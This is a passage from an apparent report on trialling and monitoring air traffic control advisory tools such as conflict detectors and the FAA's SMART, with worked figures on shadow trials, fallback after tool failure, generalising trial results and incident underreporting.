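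This exposes the tool to missing flight plans, late radar updates, storms and pilots who change their minds. It also provides far more hours than a simulator. Twenty sectors running day and night for 30 days add up to 14,400 hours. The earlier rough estimate was one serious separation loss per 14,000 hours in a sector with twelve aircraft. At that rate, such a trial would include about one, and analysts could check whether the tool would have warned of it. Real sectors are quieter at night, so the expected number would be somewhat lower.

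Scoring the tool is hard because controllers change the outcome. For example, a detector might flag aircraft A and B 15 minutes before A reaches the crossing point. A minute later, the controller, who cannot see the alert, slows B, and the two pass safely. A simple count would record a false alarm. To judge the alert, analysts have to calculate where B would have gone without the instruction, and the answer depends on their assumptions about wind and speed.

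Shadow mode also leaves out the controller's reaction to the tool. It can measure the detector's miss rate, *q*, but not *m*, the share of those misses that a controller who relies on the detector will overlook. Measuring *m* requires controllers to use the tool, so a provider needs both shadow trials and simulator runs.

The next step is limited service. The provider might use the tool in one sector, on weekdays, with no more traffic than a controller can handle without it. If the tool fails, the controller carries on as before. The risk rises when the provider uses the tool to accept more traffic or reduce staff, because returning to the earlier traffic or staffing level then takes time.

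Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller can handle 14 aircraft with the tool and 10 without, and that each aircraft takes 20 minutes to cross the sector. With 14 aircraft in the sector, one leaves every 1.4 minutes on average. If the tool fails and neighbouring sectors need five minutes to stop sending traffic, the number stays at 14 for those five minutes, then takes nearly six more to fall to 10. For almost 11 minutes, the controller has more aircraft than they can handle without the tool.

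A simulator is the right place to test those 11 minutes. If controllers cannot manage them, the provider has to lower the limit of 14, keep a second controller available or find a faster way to stop incoming traffic.

### Why a good trial may not carry over

Even a well-run comparison can mislead a provider whose traffic or staff differ from those in the trial. Suppose that a tool prevents 0.6 late detections an hour in busy traffic but adds 0.1 an hour in quiet traffic, because controllers scan less. If the trial was half busy and half quiet, the tool prevented an average of 0.25 an hour. In a sector that is busy for only 10% of the time, the change would be

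0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.03

so the tool would cause slightly more late detections than it prevents. Researchers can do this calculation only if they report busy and quiet runs separately, and only for conditions that they tested.

Simulations tend to leave out the disruptions of real traffic. A newsletter from the US controllers' union, NATCA (2015), describes simulations of new flight-scheduling procedures in which about two dozen people played the Command Center, three en route centres, airline dispatchers and pilots. Earlier runs had been "clean", but the new ones added flights that missed their release times, route changes, shifting winds and changes in how many arrivals an airport could accept. An observer then saw that a flight leaving late and hurrying to meet its arrival time could encounter another flight, a problem that was new. The simulations still left out reroutes around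 weather, a large part of what SMART is supposed to help with.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice of participants. Controllers who volunteer for a trial may be more confident with new technology than their colleagues, or more sceptical and keen to find faults. If the 20% of staff who volunteer overlook 10% of a tool's misses, and the other 80% overlook 30%, the rate for the whole unit is 26%. A provider can reduce this problem by choosing participants at random from the roster and counting trial days as normal work.

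Short runs also miss the habits that controllers form over months, and a tool's future users may differ from the people in the trial. People who test a new tool have learned to work without it, but after ten years, many of the unit's controllers may have trained with it from the start. They may use the tool better than the trial participants did but handle its failure worse, so the provider cannot keep relying on a fallback test done before the tool was introduced.

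### What monitoring in service can detect

Daily use provides more data than any simulator can. Suppose a provider keeps 50 sectors open for 16 hours a day, or 800 sector-hours daily. At one serious separation loss per 14,000 sector-hours, it should expect ten in 140,000 sector-hours, or about six months. The provider could decide in advance to investigate the tool if 16 or more occur in that period. The chance of this happening would be about 5% if the tool made no difference and about 84% if it doubled the rate.

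But a tool that doubled the rate would have caused about ten extra serious losses by the time the provider had this evidence. The provider therefore has to also monitor more frequent events, such as short-term conflict alerts, late instructions and flights at the wrong height. It should also set lower thresholds for restricting the tool while it investigates.

Monitoring can also estimate *m* far better than a trial can. If a conflict detector misses one conflict per 1,000 hours of sector work, the same provider would accumulate 59 misses in about ten weeks. A simulator trial would need the same number of first failures to show that controllers overlook fewer than 5% of them, although some of the misses in daily use would involve controllers who had already seen the detector fail. Analysts would have to replay recorded traffic to find the misses, because the detector would not have logged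 them.

Other changes appear only over time. Controllers may start rejecting advice that they used to accept, or stop opening the explanations. New routes and aircraft types may make a machine-learning tool less accurate, because it learned from older traffic. A software update may help one centre and cause problems at another.

It is harder to tell whether the tool caused a change. Incidents might fall after it is introduced because traffic fell or staffing improved. Introducing the tool at a few centres at a time, in random order, helps because the remaining centres show what would have happened without it. The FAA gave up most of this advantage with SMART when it expanded from one region to all 22 centres at once. It can still compare recommendations that managers accepted with those they rejected, but managers presumably reject the worse ones.

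Monitoring that relies on staff reports can miss a rise in incidents. In 1983, the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, considered errors and near misses a better measure of air traffic control safety than accidents, but found that many went unreported. The FAA also used them to assess controllers' proficiency, which gave controllers a reason not to report them. Suppose that incidents rise from 100 to 150 a year after a tool is introduced, while the share that staff report falls from 60% to 40%. The provider receives 60 reports in both years and sees no change. Automatic recording of separation losses avoids this problem, but it does not capture the times when a controller nearly followed bad advice. The provider depends on staff feeling safe to report those, so the retaliation that lawmakers are concerned about at the FAA would make SMART harder to monitor.
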